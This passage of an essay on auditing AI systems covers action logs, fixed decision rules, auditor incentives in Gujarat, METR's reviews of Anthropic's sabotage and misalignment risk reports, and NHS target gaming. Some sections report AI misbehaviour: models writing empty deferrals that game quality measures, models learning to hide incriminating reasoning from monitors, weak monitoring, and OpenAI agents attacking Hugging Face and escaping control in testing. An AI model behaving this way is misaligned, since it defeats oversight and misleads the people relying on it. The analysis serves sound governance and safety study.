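A log is stronger evidence than the model's account because the software that runs the tools writes it, regardless of the model's output. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Goodhart's Law* that compliance is a property of the process. An agent that skipped a consent check may give the same final answer as one that performed it, so they audit the full record of the agent's actions.

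A mechanical block stops the system from continuing until a condition holds. *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance*, a May 2026 study from the Spanish bank Santander, compared this with a written policy that the model interprets. Llama 3.1 70B handled 300 invented banking cases in each condition. It could approve a case, approve it with conditions, escalate it, defer it or decline it. With the mechanical block, fixed rules made some of these decisions instead of the model. For example, the software declined any case with both a risk score above 0.9 and a sanctions warning, and deferred any case with too much information missing.

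A deferral is useful if a human reviewer can learn from it what is missing and why that matters. Under the written policy, 27% of deferrals were empty statements such as "further review is needed because the situation is complex". With the fixed rules, that share fell to 7%, and decision accuracy rose from 42% to 91%.

These results overstate the benefit of the fixed rules. The study automatically gave a perfect score to every deferral the rules produced. The deferrals the model still wrote itself were no better than before, and about 41% of them were empty. The model deferred few cases under the written policy, so the difference between 27% and 7% could be due to chance. The study also decided which decisions were correct with a formula that used the same kinds of thresholds as the fixed rules. It covered one older model and no real customers.

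Its most useful result is that when information was missing, only 9% of deferrals were empty under the fixed rules, but only 39% of decisions were correct. An auditor who sampled the deferrals would have seen specific, well-explained documents from a system that was wrong most of the time. The measure of quality is also a proxy, because it awards points for more than 30 words and for expressions such as "specifically", both of which a model could easily learn to supply.

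Logs and blocks have gaps of their own:

- A log can show that a system opened 50 files, but not that it took any notice of what they contained.
- A block can enforce only conditions that somebody has written down precisely. In the Santander study, fixed rules decided about a third of the ordinary cases and left the rest to the model.
- An agent that can write to the place where the log is stored may be able to change it, so the log should sit somewhere the agent cannot reach.
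- A log helps only while it exists. The EU AI Act will require users of high-risk systems to keep logs under their control for at least six months, which may be too short if an applicant complains a year later.

People missed important errors in agents' logs even when they were looking for them, so a program should compare each log with the required steps and send the exceptions to a person. The same method works for human reviewers. If a log shows that someone opened 400 files for 12 seconds each, that is good evidence that the review wasn't careful. Three minutes per file is only weak evidence of a careful review, because a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it.

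### When documents cost almost nothing to write

Reviewers used to be able to learn something from governance paperwork because it took effort to write. A company that submitted a detailed, 40-page risk assessment had at least paid someone to think about the product for a few days. A language model can now write a plausible assessment in minutes from little more than a product description.

Suppose half of all suppliers analyse their risks properly, and all of those submit a detailed assessment. If faking one takes a week, perhaps a fifth of the other suppliers will do it, and a customer who receives a detailed assessment can be 83% confident that it reflects real analysis. If faking one takes ten minutes and nine-tenths of the others do it, that confidence drops to 53%, barely better than a coin toss. The honest suppliers' assessments are then much weaker evidence of real analysis, even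 though those suppliers have changed nothing.

This is mostly inference from evidence that models can produce empty deferrals and can record reasons reliably while skipping other steps. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific work, adds that a clean-looking result can contain a defect that a human cannot see when signing it off. None of this measures how many companies submit machine-written assessments without doing the analysis, or how often those assessments mislead reviewers. Even before language models, a long document was not a reliable sign of effort, as the Nimrod safety case showed. A company that did the analysis may also use a model to write it up more clearly, which helps everybody.

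Banning machine-written documents would therefore be a mistake, and trying to detect them would probably waste time. A reviewer can instead ask for things that a model cannot produce from a product description. For a risk assessment, the reviewer could pick one risk at random and ask the person who signed the document which test they ran, what they changed as a result, and where the test log is.

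## Choosing and paying the auditor

When a company chooses and pays its own auditor, even an auditor who knows which test log to ask for may have a reason not to ask. The auditor does better by passing the company, because a company that fails can hire a more lenient auditor the next year. Strict auditors therefore lose clients to lenient ones, even if nobody offers a bribe. Lenient auditors can also charge less, since an auditor who has already decided to report a pass can skip the testing.

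Suppose an auditor would lose $250,000 in future profit from a client by failing it, and would lose a licence worth $2 million if caught issuing a false pass. If a regulator re-checks 1% of reports and always spots a false pass, the expected cost of issuing one is $20,000, so the auditor makes more money by lying. Re-checking 20% of reports raises that expected cost to $400,000, which is more than the auditor would lose by failing the client.

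*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites evidence of this problem in credit ratings. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Bazerman and others have argued that even honest auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

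Anyone who writes "independent audit" into a checklist therefore has five things to decide:

- **Who appoints the auditor.** A company that makes the appointment can shop around.
- **Who pays, and how much.** If the fee is lower than the cost of the work, the auditor will probably not do all of it.
- **What the auditor can see.** An auditor who sees only what the company selects cannot tell what the company left out.
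- **Who re-checks the auditor.** Without a re-check, a false report carries little risk.
- **What becomes public.** A client that can withhold a bad report, as some New York employers did with their bias audits, will tend to publish only the good ones.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on these choices comes from an experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1996 its High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires and pays an auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state's pollution control board.

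The rules looked strict. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. No audit firm could keep the same plant for more than three consecutive years, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification. But plants that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit cost about 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind. Some auditors would supply a report for as little as 10,000. The board thought the reports too unreliable to act on and gave them little more than a formal review. Industry went to court to have the audits abolished, arguing that the board never followed them up.

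To find out how false the reports were, Duflo and colleagues arranged back-checks, in which an independent team repeats a sample of the auditor's measurements. The table shows the results at plants under the old system for suspended particles, an air pollutant with a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre.

| Reading | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Above the limit | 7% | 59% |
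| Just within it (75–100% of the limit) | 73% | 19% |
| Lower than that | 20% | 22% |

Unlike the auditors' readings, the back-checks did not cluster below the limit, as they would have if plants had cleaned up just enough to meet it. Auditors seem to have made up figures that were low enough to pass and too ordinary to attract attention. They may even have done this for some very clean plants, because inventing a narrow pass was cheaper than measuring and documenting a very low reading. Across all pollutants, 56% of back-check readings were within the limits, compared with about 85% of the auditors' readings.

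### The reform and what it changed

Working with the board, the researchers took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose about half of them for a new system. It ran for two years, 2009 and 2010, and had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
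3. Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Under the new system, the share of readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limits fell from about 29% to about 5%. Some misreporting continued, since 39% of auditors' particle readings still fell just within the limit, compared with 14% of back-checks. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at plants that had not hired them. Better auditors joining the scheme therefore can't explain the improvement.

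Plants in the new system also became cleaner. A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. The difference was 0.30 for water pollutants, but for air pollutants it could have been chance. The overall estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group and falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the highest readings. They think those readings were genuine because the same plants had long records of breaking the limits.

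An official who judged the reform by compliance rates would have missed this improvement. The largest cuts came from plants so far above the limits that they were still breaking them afterwards, so the share of readings truly within the limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could have been chance. The share that auditors reported as compliant fell by 15 points, which made the reform look like a failure on the old measure.

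The researchers introduced the four parts together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other. Back-checks alone leave an auditor with a reason to please the plant that will decide whether to rehire it. Higher pay alone does not stop a plant from paying extra for a good report, and random assignment alone does not help if the fee won't cover the measurements. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonuses for accuracy began, which is some separate evidence that they work. But the researchers did not randomise that change, so something else may have contributed.

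The result also depended on a regulator that acted on reports of high pollution. In the year before the study, the board had cut off water or electricity at about a tenth of the plants. It kept its harshest penalties for the worst polluters, and those plants then cleaned up the most. The researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves, so a permanent scheme would need another source, such as a levy on all the plants.

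### Repeating a measurement in AI

The Gujarat reform could be applied almost directly to some AI audits. A New York bias audit is mostly arithmetic, so a second auditor with the same hiring data should get the same impact ratios. A back-check could also confirm which version of a model the auditor tested, how many runs there were and whether the logs exist.

A judgement that an AI model is safe is much harder to back-check than a pollution reading. In Gujarat, the second team measured the same pollutants at the same outlets with the same methods. Two competent teams can get different scores from the same AI model because one writes better prompts or gives the model better tools, and the developer may have changed the model between their visits. No instrument measures whether "the risk of catastrophe is low". A regulator could pay auditors for agreeing with one another, but they might then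 all learn to give the expected answer.

Random assignment also needs a good supply of auditors. In the first year of the Gujarat study, 42 audit firms were working. Far fewer organisations can assess the most capable AI models, and a developer could reasonably object to sharing its secrets with one chosen at random.

### The accusations against Delve

Software companies already buy many security audits, and a dispute over one supplier, Delve, shows how hard these audits are to judge from outside. Delve is an American start-up whose software helps companies get security reports and certificates. These include SOC 2 reports, in which an outside audit firm gives its opinion on how a company protects data. Business customers often ask for a SOC 2 report before they buy.

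In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve of supplying customers with near-identical reports, and alleged that the auditors' conclusions existed before the auditors had examined any evidence. Delve denied the accusations, saying that independent, licensed auditors issue the reports and that it only provides software and templates, as its competitors do. It also said customers could bring their own auditor or choose one from its network. In April, Delve and Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed it, parted ways. Investors can leave for many reasons, including embarrassment, so the split doesn't show whether the accusations are true.

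Similar wording proves little by itself, because companies that use the same cloud services and software will have many of the same controls. Findings that never varied would be stronger evidence of a problem. Suppose a careful audit finds at least one exception, such as a former employee who still has a working password, in one company out of five. The chance that 20 careful audits in a row find none is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. A customer can also ask the auditor for dated drafts, which would show whether the conclusion came before the evidence.

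If a software supplier introduces its customers to an audit firm, the firm's most valuable relationship may be with the supplier, which wants its customers to pass quickly. This arrangement deserves scrutiny even when everyone is honest. A rule against companies choosing a lenient auditor will not help much if their software supplier can choose one for them.

### A proposal for auditing frontier developers

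*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal by Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors, would give outside auditors deep access to private information so they could check the safety and security claims of the leading AI developers. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. They would apply to the whole company, including models that only its staff use.

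The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which say how much confidence an audit can support.

| Level | How the auditor works | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on what the company provides, and mainly assesses a particular system | The best current practice, and the proposed starting point for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Sees more private information, relies less on the company's word and looks at risk across the company | The proposed near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
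| AAL-3 | Takes still less on trust and covers the company's systems and processes more fully | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out the possibility that the company deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

Depending on the level, the auditor might interview staff and examine a model's internal workings, its training, and the company's computing use and governance records. To protect secrets, the company could show some material only on its own premises and only to a few members of the audit team. The auditor would choose the tests and state the conditions under which each finding holds. A finding would lapse once one of those conditions failed, for example because the company changed the model.

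To keep auditors independent, the proposal calls for them to disclose their financial ties, for standard contract terms that make it harder to shop for a friendly auditor, and for waiting periods when people move between audit firms and AI companies. It also recommends a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since 2002. It calls for urgent work on payment methods that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. An appendix covers the risks of having those companies pay, and the alternatives.

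The American precedent shows why rules on paying auditors should not be left until later. Three former heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission testified that companies should have to change auditors regularly, but the 2002 law did not require it. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives.

Several of the co-authors work at organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so their employers could gain from more auditing. These co-authors also know what current audits miss, and the proposal warns that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise. The levels could contribute to this, because a buyer whose purchasing form asks for "an AAL-2 audit" would learn how closely the auditor examined the supplier, but not what the auditor found.

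### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports give some idea of how this works in practice. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, assesses Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage leading to catastrophe. METR read the unredacted report, a draft critique by one of Anthropic's teams, sample test data, and the evidence behind a decision that Opus 4 had not crossed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds.

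METR also gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. As a kind of back-check, it then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to look for contradictions. It managed only one interview before publication and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

Anthropic's argument relied partly on Opus 4 being unable to hide its reasoning reliably during complex tasks. If training penalises a model for what it writes in its reasoning, the model may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts and still act on them. Anthropic first answered on the checklist that training had involved a negligible amount of this pressure. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the amount may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Nothing suggests that the first answer was dishonest, but an auditor who had only collected the completed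 checklist would have recorded it as fact.

METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its published review lists three significant problems and nine minor ones. An earlier draft listed six significant and 17 minor problems, and the numbers fell partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them. Such corrections improve the final report, but they also make the company's unaided work look better than it was.

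METR's later practice deals with this. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February version of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and the 3 March revision, and published both reviews. It also saw five passages missing from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. It relied partly on a survey of how its staff used Opus 4.6. METR objected that the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

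METR agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the original report, including its own tests of the model, and wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. It still judged the report inadequate, and did so again in METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, an updated version that accounted for the corrections it expected Anthropic to make. Anthropic would have passed a checklist item that required only the outside reviewer's agreement.

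In the next, lighter review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report. METR published the review in October as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would show it if the risk were higher.

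Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, which led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to redact their review or veto its publication, but did neither.

METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research gave readers less evidence because Anthropic redacted so much of it. According to METR, the company said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR was still free to state its main conclusions, and it published a table describing the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see where they have to take METR's word.

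### How independent METR is

Anthropic chose METR for this work. METR's October 2025 review describes the process at length but does not mention who paid for it. METR is a non-profit and has said in the past that it takes no payment from AI companies for evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, the governance body that can request an outside review, would be a somewhat more independent choice to appoint the auditor. The Trust had not requested a review of the August report when Mowshowitz wrote about the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

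Social ties, as well as money, can bias an auditor. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not, arguing that METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for financial auditors, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

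METR's criticisms count in its favour, because a reviewer who only wanted to please Anthropic probably wouldn't have called the company's report far from adequate. But criticising a company's reasoning does less harm to the company than finding that its models are dangerous, and METR accepted the main conclusion in all three reviews, in October 2025, May 2026 and October 2026. A good reviewer would be expected to do that if the risk was low, but so would a lenient one. Gujarat's auditors could look credible until somebody else took the same readings, and nobody has yet repeated METR's work with the same private evidence.

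### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic has since changed the terms, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic gave up its veto over what they publish and can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

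These terms are better on access and publication, but Anthropic still appoints the evaluator. The company compares the arrangement to the examiners regulators place inside the largest banks. Those examiners work for a public authority the bank cannot dismiss, whereas METR's access depends on Anthropic's consent. Working inside the company may also strengthen the social ties that worry Gyges, although it is probably the only way to see how staff behave when they are not preparing for an audit.

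Payment is a more obvious problem with another of Anthropic's evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Yet under Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator should hold no shares in the company it evaluates and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

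Anthropic agrees that evaluation should not work this way. It says the money should come from a pool or from government, but that neither exists yet. Gujarat had no such funding either until the researchers raised it. AI developers could start a pool by paying in according to their size and letting a separate body appoint the evaluators and set their fees. That body could also write standards for what embedded evaluators may see and must report, which Stanciuc notes do not exist.

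That body would also need a way to check the evaluators without an agreed instrument. Duflo and colleagues mention the economist David Rahman's suggestion to secretly change something at random and see whether the person responsible for watching it reports the change. For AI, the body could have a developer build a hidden flaw into a copy of a model, or remove a page from a set of safety records, and count how often evaluators notice. The flaws would have to be subtle. Anthropic has run similar trials on its own auditing methods, but in 2025 METR thought they showed little because the planted behaviours were so broad and easy to trigger that it was no surprise when the auditors found them.

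## Attaching rewards and penalties

Finding a hidden flaw makes people safer only if the finding has consequences. In Gujarat, the worst polluters cleaned up the most, and they had the most to fear from the regulator. But consequences that make people take a measure seriously also give them a reason to falsify it or neglect whatever it leaves out.

### When a weaker reward works better

Suppose a safety engineer works 40 hours a week. The engineer spends some of that time closing red-team findings, which the company can count, and the rest looking for dangers nobody has thought of, which it can't. Suppose also that each kind of work is useless without the other, so the benefit to the company is the hours spent on one times the hours spent on the other. On a fixed salary, the engineer is happy to split the week evenly, as the manager asks, and the benefit is 20 × 20 = 400.

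The company then offers a bonus for each finding closed. The engineer works 48 hours, but spends 44 of them closing findings and only four looking for new dangers. The benefit falls to 44 × 4 = 176, although the manager sees the engineer working longer and spending more than twice as much time on the work the company counts.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) sets out the general theory. A reward encourages people to work harder, but it also directs their attention towards the rewarded task. If two tasks compete for the same hours and an employer can measure only one, the employer can encourage the other only by rewarding the measured one less. The harder the competing work is to measure, the weaker the reward for the measured task should be.

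In one of their examples, a homeowner can tell whether a builder finishes on time but cannot measure courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worth nothing without those qualities, the best contract in the model pays a fixed price with no bonus for finishing on time. This holds even if the builder doesn't mind a risky income.

The conclusion depends on three assumptions:

- **People do some unmeasured work without a bonus.** Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that workers enjoy their work up to a point. An engineer who did nothing on a fixed salary would need some other incentive.
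- **The tasks compete.** If closing old findings also taught the engineer where to look for new dangers, a bonus could increase both kinds of work.
- **The unmeasured work matters a great deal.** If the benefit were the sum of the hours instead of the product, the bonus would raise it from 40 to 48.

Before tying a bonus to a metric, a manager should ask what staff will stop doing to earn it. If nobody can name anything important, a strong reward may be safe.

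### Star ratings in English hospitals

The best-documented test of strong rewards and penalties comes from the National Health Service (NHS), which England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland run separately. From 2001 to 2005, the English government gave each hospital trust (a body that runs one or more hospitals) a yearly rating of zero to three stars. Ratings depended mainly on a few key targets, mostly for waiting times. Three-star trusts received public praise and less supervision. The government publicly named zero-star trusts as failing, and in the first year six of their 12 chief executives lost their jobs.

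Wales had funding increases similar to England's and also set targets for waiting times. But the Welsh government did not rank its hospitals or punish those that missed the targets, and people in the health service believed that failure brought extra money. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) compares official figures from across the UK. By March 2003, hardly anyone in England was waiting more than 12 months for a planned admission, while the share of waiting patients who had waited that long was 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

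Besley, Bevan and Burchardi (2009), in *Naming and shaming*, compared changes at individual English and Welsh hospital trusts to control for lasting differences between trusts and for events that affected both countries. They estimate that a nine-month limit on waiting times cut the number of patients waiting between nine and 12 months at a typical English trust by 67%. Earlier limits of 18, 15 and 12 months had each cut the number waiting longer than the limit to zero.

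Part of the early gain came from hospitals treating patients close to the waiting-time limit first and letting others wait longer. Without this reordering, the average wait in the first two years would have been up to a month shorter, but the effect had disappeared by the fourth year. Treating the longest-waiting patients first may be fair if patients' needs are similar, but not if someone further down the list is sicker.

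Under the multitask model, care without a target should suffer. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008) tested this in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* and found that waits fell "without apparent reductions in other aspects of patient care". However, few measures of quality existed, and national figures can hide serious harm in one clinic. Bevan and Hood cite a hospital that met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years.

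### The eight-minute ambulance target

Ambulance services across the UK had a target of reaching 75% of the most urgent (category A) calls within eight minutes. Only England made the target part of a star rating. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, report that three of England's 32 ambulance trusts met the target in 2000–01, before the ratings covered ambulances. By 2004–05, 26 of 31 did. The other three countries reached less than 60% of these calls in time. Wales lowered its target to 65% and then to 60%, and missed both.

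The ratings set no eight-minute target for less urgent calls. Throughout those years, only one English trust reached 75% of these calls within eight minutes, so the improvement was in the calls that carried penalties.

Some of the reported improvement was false. In accurate records, the number of responses declines unevenly from minute to minute, with no jump at eight minutes. NHS inspectors found suspicious jumps there and concluded that about a third of trusts had "corrected" times of just over eight minutes so that they counted as successes. The inspectors estimated that these corrections improved a trust's result by at most 6%, while reported performance had risen by up to 20%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have been real, at least if trusts did not manipulate the figures in other ways.

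The effect of reclassifying calls is harder to estimate. Each trust defined category A itself, and the share of emergency calls in that category ranged from under 10% to over 50%. Staff at many trusts alleged that control rooms put a call in category A only if an ambulance could arrive in time, or changed the category afterwards. Inspectors found hard evidence of this at only one trust. But in 2006 whistleblowers alerted the health service's fraud investigators, and an audit found that six of 31 trusts had recorded response times inaccurately. Some had changed a call's category after the job to fit the response time.

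Exposure didn't always stop the practice. Wiltshire's ambulance control room changed nearly 600 category A response times between April 2005 and July 2006, after inspectors had identified the service as one of the worst offenders and its leadership had changed at least twice. Bevan and Hood use the term "audit hole" for the lack of systematic checks on the data that decided the ratings. They suggest a cynic might see this as deliberate, since the government also wanted good figures.

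Even accurate response times were an incomplete measure. A crew that arrived after eight minutes and one second missed the target even if it saved the patient. Bevan and Hamblin argue that the government should also have measured how often crews restarted patients' hearts after cardiac arrest. England later reformed the target.

The targets both changed performance and led to gaming because managers cared about the result. Bevan and Hamblin conclude that a measure that nobody has an incentive to game will probably be too weak to improve anything, and that defences against gaming should be part of the design from the start. According to *Improving public services through ambitious targets and tough sanctions for failure*, a London School of Economics summary of Bevan's research, targets with sanctions can work when they accurately measure something important that people cannot easily manipulate,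 but gaming may undermine them when the target is only a proxy, as in policing. The summary lists ambulance response times among the measures that are hard to manipulate, but they are easier to manipulate than this suggests.

Most items on an AI checklist are closer to the policing case. A regulator can more safely impose a large penalty for hiding an incident or refusing an auditor access to logs than for a low score on a safety test, because a developer can raise the score in many ways.

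### When paper compliance is cheaper

A company that must monitor its system after release can build a real control, with staff who read the alarms and can withdraw a feature. It can also just write documents that describe one. Suppose the real control costs *R* and the paper version costs *P*. If the authorities detect the missing control with probability *d* and impose a penalty *F*, paper is cheaper on average when

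*P* + *dF* < *R*

The real control is therefore cheaper only if *d* is greater than (*R* − *P*) ÷ *F*. If the real control costs $200,000, the paper one costs $20,000 and the penalty is $500,000, *d* must be greater than 180,000 ÷ 500,000, or 36%. The table shows how this threshold changes when one figure is changed at a time.

| Change | Detection must exceed |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| Paper costs $1,000 | 39.8% |
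| Real control costs $100,000 | 16% |
| Penalty is $1 million | 18% |
| Penalty is $150,000 | Not possible, because even certain detection is too cheap |

Cheaper documents make little difference here because they were already cheap. If convincing paperwork had cost $150,000, the detection rate would have needed to exceed only 10%, and a language model that cut the cost to $1,000 would raise that threshold to 39.8%. Cheaper paperwork therefore weakens most the requirements whose paperwork used to be expensive to fake. A regulator that can't raise penalties or inspect more often could still make the real control cheaper, for example by giving companies a good monitoring tool.

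In this formula, *d* is the chance that somebody notices the missing control. If a reviewer checks only for a monitoring plan, *d* is close to zero, because the plan exists. Mistaken penalties raise the *d* required. If a company with a real control still has a 10% chance of the same penalty, *d* has to exceed 46% instead of 36%, because doing the work no longer fully protects the company.

The model omits several reasons to choose the real control. Managers may have a conscience, victims may sue, and the control may prevent an expensive failure. Reputation also matters. Bevan and Hamblin describe an experiment with 24 Wisconsin hospitals. Those whose results were made public made significantly greater efforts to improve than those that saw their results privately or not at all. The hospitals did not lose patients, and their managers seem to have acted to protect their reputations.

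Other factors that the model leaves out make paper compliance more attractive. A start-up may go bankrupt before it pays a penalty, and the manager who chose the cheap option may have left by the time anyone finds out. The model also covers only companies that know their control is missing, not those that sincerely rely on one that doesn't work.

### Fines under AI laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI developers, according to the American Enterprise Institute's report *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The maximum fines under the California and New York laws are far below those in the EU AI Act.

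| Law | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, banned practices | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, most duties for high-risk systems and general-purpose models | €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1%, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

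For a developer with an annual turnover of 10 billion, in either currency, a real control might cost 30 million more than the paperwork alone. At the EU's 3% rate, the maximum fine is 300 million, so the real control is cheaper once the chance of detection exceeds 10%. If the penalty were a single fine of 1 million, the paperwork alone would be cheaper even if detection were certain. However, regulators seldom impose the maximum, and the EU's fines for high-risk systems will have little effect until the duties begin in December 2027.

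SB 53's full duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum fine for one violation is always less than 0.2% of a year's revenue, though fines for several violations could add up to more. Amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, would have linked penalties to the cost of the model's computing power. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* gives the limits as 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or $50 million and $150 million for a model that cost $500 million in computing.

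The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) lists the violations a large developer can be fined for under SB 53, including failing to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own safety framework. Fining a developer for not following its framework turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, but the developer still writes the promise and can reduce its exposure by making it vaguer. Karnofsky's argument about overly costly thresholds also applies here.

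*OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports an allegation by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and did not do so. It would have been much harder to accuse a developer that had promised only to consider publishing them.

A fine also does nothing about events outside the law's scope. SB 53 did not cover the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). When California sued OpenAI in November over the attack, it relied on older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI misled the public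 about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. The state still has to prove this, but the case shows that a developer's legal risk can exceed the fines in AI laws.

The complaint also says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The public benefits from knowing this, but a company whose admissions are used against it may keep worse records or admit less next time. Penalties should therefore be much higher for concealing a failure than for promptly reporting one. Bevan and Hood describe a London hospital trust that twice drew attention to failures in its own heart and lung transplant programme, then voluntarily suspended the work. Punishing it as harshly as a trust that hid patient deaths would have taught other hospitals not to report their own failures.

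New York City's hiring law has the opposite weakness. Its fines run up to $1,500 a day, so an employer that broke it for a year could owe about $550,000, similar to the penalty in the example above. But the city found only one problem in two years, so an employer had little reason to expect a fine.

### Bonuses and job design inside a company

The company pays the fines, but the people who complete its checklists respond to their own pay and promotion prospects. An engineer who earns a bonus for launching on time has a reason to skip difficult safety work, even if skipping it would hurt the company.

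Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can encourage a task by rewarding it or by reducing the rewards for competing tasks. For safety work that is hard to measure, the second method is usually better. A company worried about rushed reviews should reduce its launch bonus before considering a bonus for completed reviews, which would mostly lead staff to fill in more forms.

In their model, it also helps to split jobs so that one person does the easily measured tasks, with strong rewards, and another does the rest on steadier pay. On the invented release form, engineers could still earn bonuses for working features, but the person who signs the release approval would have a fixed salary and a manager outside the product team. A drawback is that engineers may come to treat safety as somebody else's job. The approver would also still have a financial stake in the release if they own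 shares that will rise after a successful launch.

Ownership can also make people think further ahead. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that fast-food franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus for sales or profit. A franchisee also owns the restaurant's future value, which discourages neglecting it for quick sales. An AI company could create a similar incentive by holding back part of a launch bonus for three years and cancelling it if serious harm emerges. This would work better for security breaches, because the company will probably learn of them, than for unfair rejections of job applicants, which may never come to its attention.

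Paying staff a bonus for reporting few incidents is the riskiest choice, because the same staff decide what to report. They would be in the same position as the ambulance control rooms.

### Protecting staff who report failures

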